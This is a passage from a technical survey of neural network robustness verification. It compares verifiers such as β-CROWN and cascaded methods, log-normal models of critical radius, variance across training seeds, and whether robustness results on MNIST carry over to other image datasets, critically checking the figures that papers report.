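Newer verifiers again use linear relaxations, but combine them with branch and bound. In the two-unit example, suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is inactive, the linear bound falls from 3 to the true maximum of 2. If it is active, the bound stays at 3 until the verifier also splits on the second unit, which lowers it to 2 in both cases. The bound is therefore exact after three cases, while the semidefinite relaxation alone is still off by 0.41.

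β-CROWN made this fast enough for the networks above by computing the bounds for many cases at once on a GPU. GCP-CROWN added cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that several units must satisfy together. BICCOS derives such inequalities from cases that the search has already ruled out. *Clip-and-Verify* uses the splits to shrink the range of inputs that each case has to cover. If a split implies $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, neither input can exceed 0, so the verifier can recompute its bounds on a quarter of the original square. The tool that won the 2025 competition had this method built in, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

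The table compares the 2020 results with those *Clip-and-Verify* reports for the same networks. The best verified accuracies all come from combining clipping with BICCOS. The MNIST radius is 0.3, not 0.1.

| Network and radius | 2020: attack / semidefinite | 2025: upper bound / β-CROWN / best verified | Gap in 2020 | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST, 0.3 | 80.0% / 43.4% | 76.5% / 71.0% / 76.0% | 36.6 | 0.5 |
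| CNN-A-Adv-4, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.4% / 40.0% | 49.5% / 46.5% / 48.5% | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.6% / 47.8% | 57.5% / 51.0% / 56.5% | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0% / 39.6% | 53.0% / 42.0% / 48.0% | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.0% / 46.0% | 63.5% / 55.0% / 60.5% | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0% / 32.8% | 65.0% / 47.0% / 51.5% | 31.2 | 13.5 |

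Newer verifiers have shrunk four of the six gaps by at least 80% and the other two, for CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv, by about 60%. These percentages are approximate because the samples differ. The main 2020 results used 500 images, while the 2025 figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a sample of 200.

Progress on the hardest network, CNN-B-Adv, has slowed. β-CROWN proved 94 of 200 images robust, and three further methods added nine, leaving 27 undecided. The verifiers are far faster than the 2020 solver, taking an average of about eight seconds per image they prove robust on this network.

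In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues sped up the search without solving more tasks. For the first five rounds of the search, their method tries splits on 15 candidate units, looking two splits ahead, before choosing one. α,β-CROWN solved 83 of 200 tasks for CNN-A-Mix, 93 for CNN-B-Adv and 141 for the MNIST network both with and without this step, but the step cut average times by 16% to 22%. These counts are not verified accuracies, because they include tasks solved by finding a counterexample. Each count is one below the number of images that β-CROWN proved in the 2025 comparison (84, 94 and 142) and well below the best results there, so the team probably ran the tool without cutting planes.

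### What the narrower gaps settle

Most of the 2020 gap between the verified accuracies and the upper bounds came from missing proofs. The upper bounds have stayed about the same, while the verified accuracies have risen towards them. For the three networks in the table with the narrowest gaps, the upper bound overstates robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. If those upper bounds come from attacks, as such bounds usually do, the attacks gave nearly exact estimates of robust accuracy on these networks.

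This matters for the CIFAR-10 comparison at 2/255 between an adversarially trained teacher and its certified student. The teacher is more robust if the attack overstates its robust accuracy by less than 4.02 points. The overstatement is at most three points for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks in the table, so the teacher is probably more robust. However, the teacher has seven layers, more than any network here, and the overstatement could be as high as 13.5 points on CNN-B-Adv.

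Some rankings are now certain for the images tested. CNN-A-Mix-4 is robust on at least 56.5% of them and CNN-A-Mix on at most 53.0%, so training with the larger radius made this design more robust. The ranking is still open for CNN-B because the possible ranges overlap. The robust accuracy of CNN-B-Adv-4 is between 60.5% and 63.5%, and that of CNN-B-Adv is between 51.5% and 65.0%.

The newer figures also show a second case in which the verifier ranked two networks in the wrong order, this time with neither network trained for it. In 2020 the linear relaxation proved 38.9% of images robust for CNN-A-Adv-4 and 20.4% for the larger CNN-B-Adv-4. The larger network is actually more robust by at least 11 points, since its robust accuracy is at least 60.5% and the smaller network's is at most 49.5%. The two linear figures come from different numbers of images, 1,000 and 500, but that is very unlikely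 to explain a reversed gap of 18 points.

The CIFAR-10 networks with the narrowest gaps, three points or less, were all trained with twice the radius that the verifier checked, and they have lower test accuracy than the two trained with the smaller radius. CNN-B-Adv has the highest test accuracy and the widest gap. A study that kept only networks with nearly exact results would therefore favor strong adversarial training, even if it excluded networks with certified training.

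### Combining verifiers to reduce the mismatch

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, treat a mismatch between a network's training and the verifier as a source of bias when comparing networks. To reduce this bias, they run several proof methods in order of increasing computation. A fast linear method checks the images first, and a semidefinite method then checks only those the linear method couldn't prove robust. An image counts as robust if any method proves it, so the combined verified accuracy can't be lower than that of the best single method.

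Tests of the idea used two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. Grad-NN was trained with a semidefinite technique and LP-NN with a linear bound. These are probably the same two networks as MLP-SDP and MLP-LP, so the results add little independent evidence of the mismatch. The table gives their linear verified accuracy and their accuracy under attack.

| Radius ε | Grad-NN: linear / attack | LP-NN: linear / attack |
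|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% / 90% | 82% / 88% |
| 0.15 | 14% / 84% | 80% / 88% |
| 0.2 | 14% / 72% | 78% / 84% |
| 0.25 | 14% / 42% | 78% / 78% |

At ε = 0.1, the semidefinite method proved 88% of images robust for Grad-NN, so LP-NN can't be more robust on these images, despite its 40-point lead under the linear method. At 0.2 and 0.25, the linear method ranks the networks correctly, because LP-NN's verified accuracy is higher than Grad-NN's accuracy under attack. The mismatch between verifier and training always distorts the measured gap between the networks, but whether it also reverses their ranking depends on how much their true robustness differs.

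The semidefinite results for LP-NN are not reliable. They are identical to those for Grad-NN at every radius, including the average time per image, which is 328.98 minutes for both at ε = 0.1. Two networks with different weights are unlikely to match to a hundredth of a minute. At ε = 0.25, both reportedly have 22% semidefinite verified accuracy, although the linear method alone verifies 78% accuracy for LP-NN. The figures most likely belong to Grad-NN, since a separate experiment on only that network gives the same ones. Maleki and colleagues cite the identical scores as evidence that an independent verifier removes the mismatch, but that argument fails if one column is a copy.

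Other figures may also be unreliable. The basic cascade's running times equal the semidefinite time multiplied by the share of images that the linear method failed to prove, which suggests they were calculated rather than measured. The text in one place gives LP-NN's linear verified accuracy as 88%, but the results table gives 82%. Every percentage in the accuracy results is even, which would fit a sample of about 50 images. With so few images, a difference of a few points between networks could easily be due to chance.

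The principle is sound without these experiments, but it guarantees less than the term "model-agnostic" implies. Adding a verifier can only reduce a network's shortfall, while the error in a ranking depends on the difference between two networks' shortfalls. That difference can grow if the added verifier suits one network and does nothing for the other. The best combination of methods in the 2025 comparison still leaves a shortfall of up to 13.5 points for CNN-B-Adv and at most one point for CNN-A-Adv-4.

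## Does a result from one small network hold for the next one?

An exact measurement describes one set of weights, so a claim about networks in general needs the same result from several of them. A 2025 result from Bosman and colleagues seemed to meet this standard. They measured the critical ε of up to 100 test images on each of twelve small MNIST networks, and the values fitted a log-normal distribution for eleven of the networks. If that held generally, a researcher could measure a few dozen images, fit a curve and estimate the network's robustness on the rest of the images.

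A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Most values then lie near the low end and a few are much larger. The mean of the logarithms and their standard deviation, which measures their spread, determine the whole distribution.

### How the team measured critical ε

The team searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. Their binary search tested two radii at once, splitting the remaining range into three parts, and cancelled a run if the other's result made it unnecessary. With a one-hour limit per run, the average wait per training image was 6,717 seconds, down from 9,781 when testing one radius at a time. Processor time rose from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds because the cancelled runs had already used some. Eight runs at once shortened the wait to 4,433 seconds but used 27,234 seconds of processor time.

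Some verifier runs time out or run out of memory. Suppose the verifier proves an image robust at 0.003, fails to finish at 0.005 and finds a counterexample at 0.007. The team then records 0.003 as a lower bound on the critical ε, with a gap of 0.004 between that bound and the counterexample. On the twelve networks, unfinished runs widened the gap in 61 of 2,301 cases, so these measurements are close to exact.

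### What the statistical test can detect

The team compared the measured values with a log-normal curve using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each radius $x$, let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ images whose critical ε is at most $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the share that the log-normal curve predicts. The test statistic uses the largest difference between the two:

$$K_n = \sqrt{n}\;\max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|.$$

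At the usual 5% level, the test rejects the curve if $K_n$ exceeds about 1.36. This requires a difference of about 13.5 percentage points somewhere along the curve with 100 images, or 6.8 points with 400.

A curve that passes the test may still be wrong. For example, if a log-normal and a normal distribution both have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.035, typical values for these networks, their cumulative curves are never more than 9.4 percentage points apart. A sample of 100 values from the normal distribution would therefore often pass as log-normal. The distinction matters because J. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that the approximate critical ε of some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks followed a normal distribution.

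The test is also weak for the least robust images. If the fitted curve puts 5% of images below some radius and the true share is 10%, the test would probably miss the five-point difference, even though twice as many images are fragile as the curve predicts.

Fitting the curve to the same images makes the test even more lenient, because fitting moves the curve closer to the data. The correct threshold for 100 images then falls to about nine points, so a researcher who keeps the usual threshold will accept too many curves.

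### What happened with more images

Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurement on five of the networks with 400 other training images. The new values did not differ significantly from the old ones, but the test now rejected the log-normal curve. The team attributes this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid.

The grid is a fair objection, because rounding every critical ε down to a multiple of 0.002 can move the cumulative curve by about three percentage points for a typical network and by six or seven for the least robust one. Six or seven points is about the test's whole threshold for 400 images. Sample size alone is not a fair objection, because a larger sample lets the test detect smaller errors in the curve but does not make it reject an exactly correct curve more often.

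Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, checked the assumption in another way, by estimating the radius below which 5% of a network's critical ε values lie. For three of the twelve networks, he had about 1,000 images each, enough to estimate this radius without assuming a distribution. He then estimated it again 100 times per network, each time from about 30 images and assuming a log-normal distribution. The 95% intervals from these runs overlapped the interval from the full data in 95, 81 and 86 of the 100 runs. Two intervals can overlap even if one of them misses the true value, so 81 and 86 are poor results.

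Kielhöfer concluded that the log-normal assumption was "overly restrictive" and that the true distributions were close to log-normal but not exactly so. Individual estimates could be far off. For one network, the 5% radius was between 0.017 and 0.025 on the full data, while the intervals estimated from 30 images ranged from 0.004–0.010 to 0.026–0.047. Some of the error may come from the procedure, which stopped adding images as soon as the interval was narrow enough or no log-normal curve fitted. With the assumption, a run for this network took 62 hours on average instead of 9,631.

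One possible cause of the misfit is that robustness differs between the ten digits. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the critical ε values of MNIST classifiers usually differ significantly between classes, and a mixture of ten different log-normal curves is not itself log-normal. Kielhöfer suggested using a mixture model instead.

*Robustness Margin*, a later paper by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues on the same three networks, is more favourable to the log-normal curve. The team drew samples of 10 to 850 images, 1,000 times for each size, and used a standard formula for the log-normal interval. At every size, the range of estimates overlapped the best estimate from the full data. This overlap is easy to achieve because the range covers almost all of the 1,000 intervals and is much wider than most of them. To identify the more robust of two networks reliably, the log-normal method needed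 about 100 images and the assumption-free method at least 200. The results support the log-normal curve as a useful approximation for three ordinarily trained networks, and the team says it needs testing on more.

### Other training methods and other layers

Bosman and colleagues also adversarially trained two of the twelve designs, the least robust (nn) and the most robust (relu_4_1024). One version used PGD and the other used FGSM, a single-step attack. They also measured two convolutional MNIST designs with several kinds of training. The table gives results on test images. An image counts as unresolved if at least one run failed between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a counterexample.

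| MNIST network | Training | Mean critical ε (lower bound) | Unresolved images | Average gap | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | ordinary | 0.031 | 5% | 0.002 | not rejected |
| nn | FGSM | 0.174 | 31% | 0.003 | rejected |
| nn | PGD | 0.268 | 35% | 0.003 | rejected |
| relu_4_1024 | ordinary | 0.073 | 19% | 0.003 | not rejected |
| relu_4_1024 | FGSM | 0.223 | 36% | 0.003 | rejected |
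| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 0.290 | 31% | 0.003 | rejected |
| convSmall | ordinary | 0.138 | 76% | 0.012 | rejected |
| convSmall | DiffAI | 0.149 | 73% | 0.006 | rejected |
| convSmall | PGD | 0.159 | 98% | 0.037 | not rejected |
| convMedG | ordinary | 0.127 | 78% | 0.016 | rejected |
| convMedG | PGD, radius 0.1 | 0.133 | 99% | 0.053 | rejected |
| convMedG | PGD, radius 0.3 | 0.288 | 100% | 0.036 | rejected |

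The log-normal pattern therefore did not hold when the training method or layer type changed. The four rejections for fully connected networks are the most informative, because their gaps are barely wider than one grid step. The rejections for convolutional networks could partly reflect unfinished proofs, and the one convolutional network that passed had unresolved runs on 98% of its images.

Robust networks may depart from the pattern because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, which puts every image within 0.5 of a uniformly grey one. A network gives that grey image a single label, so only images with the same label can have a critical ε of 0.5 or more. A log-normal curve has no upper limit. This mismatch hardly matters when the mean critical ε is 0.07, but when the mean is 0.29 the values have to bunch up below 0.5. For ordinary networks, Bosman and colleagues suggest that the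 log-normal pattern is linked to the gradients in training, which tend to be nearly log-normal, but they do not know how one would lead to the other.

On CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, the measurements were too incomplete to show whether results from one network hold for another. For the CIFAR-10 networks, between 19% and 62% of the correctly classified test images had no result at any radius. The runs used graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory and produced 103,369 errors and 871 timeouts. Better hardware might produce results for many of these images.

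Four of the five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks passed the log-normal test on test images, but on samples of only 17 to 25 images. With samples this small, the measured curve can be 26 to 32 points away from the log-normal curve before the test rejects the fit. On GTSRB, the ordinary network of one fully connected design failed and both adversarially trained versions passed, the reverse of the MNIST pattern. The ordinary network had a mean critical ε of 0.008, about two steps on the 1/255 grid that the team used for these photographs. No smooth curve fits such coarse values well, so its failure is weak evidence too. The convolutional GTSRB networks could not be tested because some images had a recorded critical ε of zero, which has no logarithm.

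The team chose not to replace the unsolved CIFAR-10 images with easier ones, because that would have biased the results towards images that are easy to verify.

### Which findings carried over

Two other findings held up better across networks than the log-normal curve. First, critical ε values did not differ significantly between training and test images for any of the twelve networks or for the networks in the table. This is also a failure to reject the null hypothesis, with the same weakness as before, but the large overlap between the samples supports it. Second, adversarial training raises the critical ε, by a factor of three to nine on the two fully connected designs.

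The results for the convolutional networks do not clearly contradict the second finding, because the verifier's failures leave the true mean radius uncertain. For convMedG, PGD training at radius 0.1 raised the mean lower bound only from 0.127 to 0.133, but the average gap between the lower bound and the smallest counterexample grew from 0.016 to 0.053. The mean radius of the smallest counterexample therefore rose from 0.143 to 0.186, so the true mean may have risen by almost nothing or by nearly half.

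Rankings of networks transferred less well, even among the twelve ordinary ones. At ε = 0.012, a network called net was robust on all the training images it classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 was robust on 93% of those it classified correctly. At ε = 0.04, the order reversed, with net at 49% and relu_4_1024 at 66%.

Which images are fragile also varies between networks. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε in each network and computed the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over all pairs of networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Rankings tended to be more alike for networks of similar design.

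### Choosing networks that others have used

Bosman and colleagues used networks that appear in many verification studies, to reduce the bias of choosing designs and training settings themselves. This keeps a team from trying many designs and reporting only those that fit a pattern. But the sample still favors networks that verifiers can solve, because earlier researchers had picked them for verification. The team started with 15 networks and dropped three that caused errors.

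Many of the twelve networks are also similar to one another. Six have three, six or nine layers and otherwise differ mainly in width, from 50 to 200 units per layer. Three more have layers of 256 units and differ in depth. The pattern held in eleven of the twelve, but this is much weaker evidence than eleven unrelated networks would provide. None of the twelve had convolutional layers or adversarial training, the two changes that broke the pattern.

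### The same network trained ten times

Bosman and colleagues had one trained copy of each ordinary design, so a difference between two networks could come from the design or from chance in training. Training starts with random weights and shows the images in random order, both controlled by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects robustness.

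They trained ten copies of a small four-layer residual network on MNIST, and ten more to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They reduced the Mars photographs to MNIST's format, 28 by 28 grey pixels. Only the seed differed between copies, and none had adversarial or certified training. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several radii, with a limit of five minutes per image.

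The table gives the mean and standard deviation of verified accuracy over the ten networks. The last column gives the correlation between a network's score on the first 50 images and its score on the other 50.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Mean verified accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
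| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

On MNIST, the best and worst seeds differed in robustness by up to 83 points. Test accuracy, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Le and Cao stress this contrast, but it arises partly because they stopped training each network at the same test accuracy.

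The choice of radius also magnifies the spread between seeds. Between 0.006 and 0.008, mean verified accuracy on MNIST falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. If the ten networks have similar curves shifted to slightly larger or smaller radii, a standard deviation of 28.9 points at ε = 0.007 corresponds to a shift of about 0.001, or a seventh of the radius. The seeds would then differ moderately in the radius at which they reach a given accuracy, even though their accuracies differ widely at a single radius on the steepest part of the curve.

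### Robustness or difficulty of proof?

A timeout lowers verified accuracy just as a counterexample does, so part of the spread may come from the verifier. Since verified accuracy $V$ is robust accuracy $R$ minus the shortfall $G$, its variance over seeds is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(G) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, G).$$

If all ten networks were robust on nearly every image, $R$ would hardly vary and almost all of the spread would be in $G$. The networks would then differ mainly in how easy they are to verify.

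For MNIST, timeouts are a more likely explanation for the low pass rates than a real lack of robustness. In the ordinary networks that Bosman and colleagues measured, the mean critical ε was at least 0.027, and in the two convolutional ones it was at least 0.127. These values are 4 to 20 times the radius of 0.007 at which only about half the images passed in Le and Cao's test. Their pass rate also fell from 81.6% to 22.3% when the radius grew by a third, which would be remarkably abrupt for a real loss of robustness. A time limit can easily produce such a drop, because a larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable. Le and Cao report neither attack accuracy nor the number of timeouts, either of which would help settle the question.

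### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

Le and Cao split the 100 images in half to see whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others. They conclude that it does on MNIST, where the lowest correlation was 96.6%, but may not on the Mars images, where the lowest was 31.1%.

The size of the differences between networks explains much of this contrast. With 50 images and a pass rate near 62%, chance alone can move a network's score by up to about seven points. The MNIST networks differ by far more than that, so chance barely changes their order. The Mars networks' scores at ε = 0.0006 had a standard deviation of only 5.9 points on all 100 images, so chance can easily reorder them. The correlation of 31.1% is what one would expect if the networks' true scores had a standard deviation of about four points, but it is a rough figure, since with ten networks its 95% interval runs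 from about −40% to 79%. More images per network would show whether the small differences on the Mars images are stable.

Le and Cao argue that the choice of seed matters even when a user deploys only one network and the proof applies to that network. Picking the best of ten seeds after verification, they say, amounts to tuning on the test images, and a large gain from a different random start gives little reason to think that the network has learned the structure of the task. Their objection is strong against a claim about a training method or a design, but weaker against a proof for a deployed network, which is valid for the images it covers however the developer chose the seed.

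However, papers often make claims about methods. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness and found that the largest improvement in each was between 2.04 and 9.85 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals. On the Mars images, the standard deviation between seeds is typically six points, so the difference between two networks trained by the same method would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Most of the surveyed improvements are smaller than that.

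The comparison would be more convincing if the networks were of the same kind. The surveyed papers propose methods that make networks provably robust, while Le and Cao trained theirs without considering verification and chose radii at which the verifier begins to fail. Certified training leaves few unstable ReLUs and little shortfall, so it might also reduce the spread between seeds. Ten seeds of one small architecture with no robust training cannot show whether it does.

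## Do results on MNIST hold for other image data?

Most exact robustness measurements come from networks that classify MNIST digits. Nearly all of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are almost black or almost white, which is not true of most photographs. A network can therefore rely only on whether each pixel is above or below a threshold, such as 0.5.

Thresholding removes most small changes. At a radius of 0.3, a pixel with value 0.05 can move between 0 and 0.35, and one with value 0.95 can move between 0.65 and 1. Neither can cross 0.5, so changing them doesn't affect the thresholded image. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross 0.5, and in MNIST these are mostly the soft edges of pen strokes.

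Thresholding at the midpoint does not protect a mid-grey value in a CIFAR-10 photograph, such as 128 on the scale from 0 to 255. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker can move that value anywhere from 120 to 136 and so choose which side of the midpoint it falls on. Moving the threshold only exposes other values. If an image's 3,072 values were spread evenly over the scale, an attacker could push about 6% of them, nearly 200, across any threshold away from the ends. Thresholding would also erase the shades that distinguish one photograph from another.

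### What adversarial training learned on MNIST

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adversarially trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. Its first convolutional layer has 32 filters, or sets of weights. After training, the network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

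$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel $x$, which is zero until the pixel exceeds $\beta/\alpha$. If that threshold is 0.4, for example, no change of up to 0.3 can switch the unit on for a pixel below 0.1. A second copy, trained from another random start, learned the same kind of first layer.

Mądry and colleagues also built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), however, MNIST networks with a fixed thresholding layer needed far fewer training images to become robust on new ones. The layer gives two outputs per pixel, $\max(0, x - \varepsilon)$ and $\max(0, x - (1-\varepsilon))$, where ε is the training radius.

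The arithmetic shows why two outputs are enough. At ε = 0.3, the next layer can combine them into

$$\frac{\max(0, x-0.3) - \max(0, x-0.7)}{0.4},$$

which is 0 for every $x$ up to 0.3 and 1 for every $x$ from 0.7 upwards. Any allowed change to a pure black or pure white pixel disappears completely. At the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the two thresholds would be 0.03 and 0.97, and a change to any value well between them would pass through at full size.

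Thresholding also makes the first layer easier to verify, because a thresholding unit is unstable only if its pixel lies within ε of the threshold. On a black-and-white image, every such unit is stable at ε = 0.3 if the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.7. Later layers can contain many unstable units, so an adversarially trained MNIST network may still be hard to verify.

### How much of the robustness is thresholding?

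In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with an ordinary convolutional network that classifies images after every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1. They also tested their own model, which learns to generate each digit and picks the digit most likely to have produced the image. The version of their model in the table also rounds pixels.

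They measured changes in three ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, and the radius ε limits this distance. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels changed. The table gives the median distance to the nearest adversarial example that any of their attacks found, followed by the attack accuracy at a fixed limit.

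| Network | Test accuracy | ℓ∞: median / accuracy at 0.3 | ℓ2: median / accuracy at 1.5 | ℓ0: median / accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| Generative, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

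Schott and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network is not much better than simple rounding. The two have the same median ℓ∞ distance, but at 0.3, the radius used in training, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is 24 points higher. Rounding alone raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 64% and lowers test accuracy by 0.6 points, which suggests that a large part of the robustness comes from the data.

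The ranking also depends on the radius. The adversarially trained network beats the generative one at 0.3, but Schott and colleagues note that a radius of 0.35 would strongly favour the generative model. All these figures are upper bounds on robustness.

The adversarially trained network does much worse against other kinds of change. Changing four pixels fools it on half the images, while the ordinary network needs nine. Its median ℓ2 distance is 1.4, only slightly above the ordinary network's 1.1. Mądry and colleagues had reported good ℓ2 robustness using PGD, and Schott and colleagues read a median above 5 from those results. The figure of 1.4 came from an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. Thresholding may well explain the difference, because a unit that is switched off has zero slope and gives PGD no direction to follow.

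### One small network on four datasets

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, trained one small convolutional design with the same methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes in MNIST's 28 by 28 greyscale format, but with many intermediate shades.

Besides ordinary and adversarial training, the table covers three methods that aim at provable robustness. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a bound from a linear relaxation. MMR enlarges the region around each training image in which no ReLU switches, and pushes the decision boundary away from the image. MMR+AT combines MMR with adversarial training. Croce and Hein ran several attacks and a mixed-integer verifier, with 120 seconds per image, on the first 1,000 test images. The table shows their error bounds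 converted to ranges of robust accuracy.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | GTSRB, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–11.5% | 0% | 1.6–28.9% | 0–11.4% |
| Adversarial | 0–95.3% | 27.0–74.6% | 17.7–68.3% | 11.5–47.5% |
| KW | 95.6% | 67.6% | 63.4–63.9% | 52.0–53.4% |
| MMR | 94.0% | 66.4–66.8% | 50.4–50.5% | 39.0–42.3% |
| MMR+AT | 96.4% | 69.3–72.5% | 61.6–61.7% | 45.8–51.3% |

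Some robustness rankings are the same on all four datasets. KW is more robust than MMR, MMR+AT is more robust than MMR alone, and the ordinary network is less robust than any of these three, which were trained for provable robustness. The verifier leaves a wide gap for adversarial training on every dataset, from 36 points on CIFAR-10 to 95 on MNIST, although newer verifiers would probably narrow it.

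MMR+AT is ahead of KW on the two grey datasets, but KW is ahead on the two colour ones. The ranges don't overlap, so this reversal is certain for these networks and images. It is less clear whether the methods cause it, because the guaranteed lead is at most 17 images in 1,000 and each method has only one network per dataset. On the Mars frost images, changing only the random seed moved verified accuracy by several points. The radii also differ between the grey and colour datasets.

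Fashion-MNIST is the most useful comparison because the network design, number of pixels and radius are the same as for MNIST. The best network's robust accuracy falls from 96.4% on MNIST to between 69.3% and 72.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Clothes are harder to classify than digits, but that explains only part of the fall, since the same network's test accuracy drops by less, from 98.8% to 85.5%. KW training lowers test accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST, 12.4 on Fashion-MNIST, 8.8 on GTSRB and 15.6 on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST images are also small and grey, so those properties alone can't explain the small loss on MNIST.

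*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also suggests that robustness depends on the image data. It compares three network designs, each trained separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST version was more robust at every stage of training examined, except that one design showed no difference after its first pass through the data.

Croce and Hein's results extend the warning about other kinds of change beyond MNIST. They also tested ℓ1 changes, where the limit is on the total size of all pixel changes. The proof methods certified most images for the KW networks above under ℓ∞ changes, but none under ℓ1 changes on any dataset. On GTSRB, an ℓ1 attack succeeded on 87.8% of images for the KW network and 60.5% for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 51.9% for the KW network and 61.0% for the ordinary one, so ℓ∞ training does not always make a network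 weaker against other changes.

### Do certified training methods keep their order?

*CTBENCH* makes a larger comparison of six certified methods, tuned separately for each dataset. The table lists the methods with the highest and lowest verified accuracy in each setting, and the rank of TAPS.

| Dataset and radius | Highest | Lowest | Difference | Rank of TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS, 98.52% | CROWN-IBP, 98.21% | 0.31 points | 1 |
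| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS, 93.95% | STAPS, 93.64% | 0.31 points | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 64.41% | IBP, 55.99% | 8.42 points | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 35.41% | CROWN-IBP, 32.59% | 2.82 points | 4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, 27.73% | IBP, 19.82% | 7.91 points | 4 |

TAPS ranks first at both MNIST radii and fourth in every other setting. Part of this reversal is certain for the networks that Mao and colleagues trained. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the TAPS network is robust on at least 98.52% of images and the MTL-IBP network on at most 98.44%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP is robust on at least 64.41% and TAPS on at most 62.62%. But the MNIST lead may be as small as eight images in 10,000, and a different seed could easily reverse it. MNIST is a poor dataset for choosing between these methods because their results on it differ so little.

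MTL-IBP has higher verified accuracy than plain IBP in all five settings, and it is certainly more robust in all but MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The choice of settings can also change how methods rank. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an earlier study reported 71.52% test accuracy and 53.97% verified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, while *CTBENCH* reports 67.60% and 57.11%. Neither result is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared methods across whole ranges of trade-offs between test and verified accuracy, and found that SABR generally did best when test accuracy was high and MTL-IBP when verified accuracy was high. Rankings may therefore differ between two datasets only because researchers chose different trade-offs.

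### A reported reversal between interval and PGD training

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026), a preprint from a hackathon project, reports a much larger reversal. On MNIST at a radius of 0.08, it reports a verified accuracy of 78% for IBP training and 65% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.006, it reports 1% for IBP and 67% for PGD. The paper concludes that the best training method depends on the dataset.

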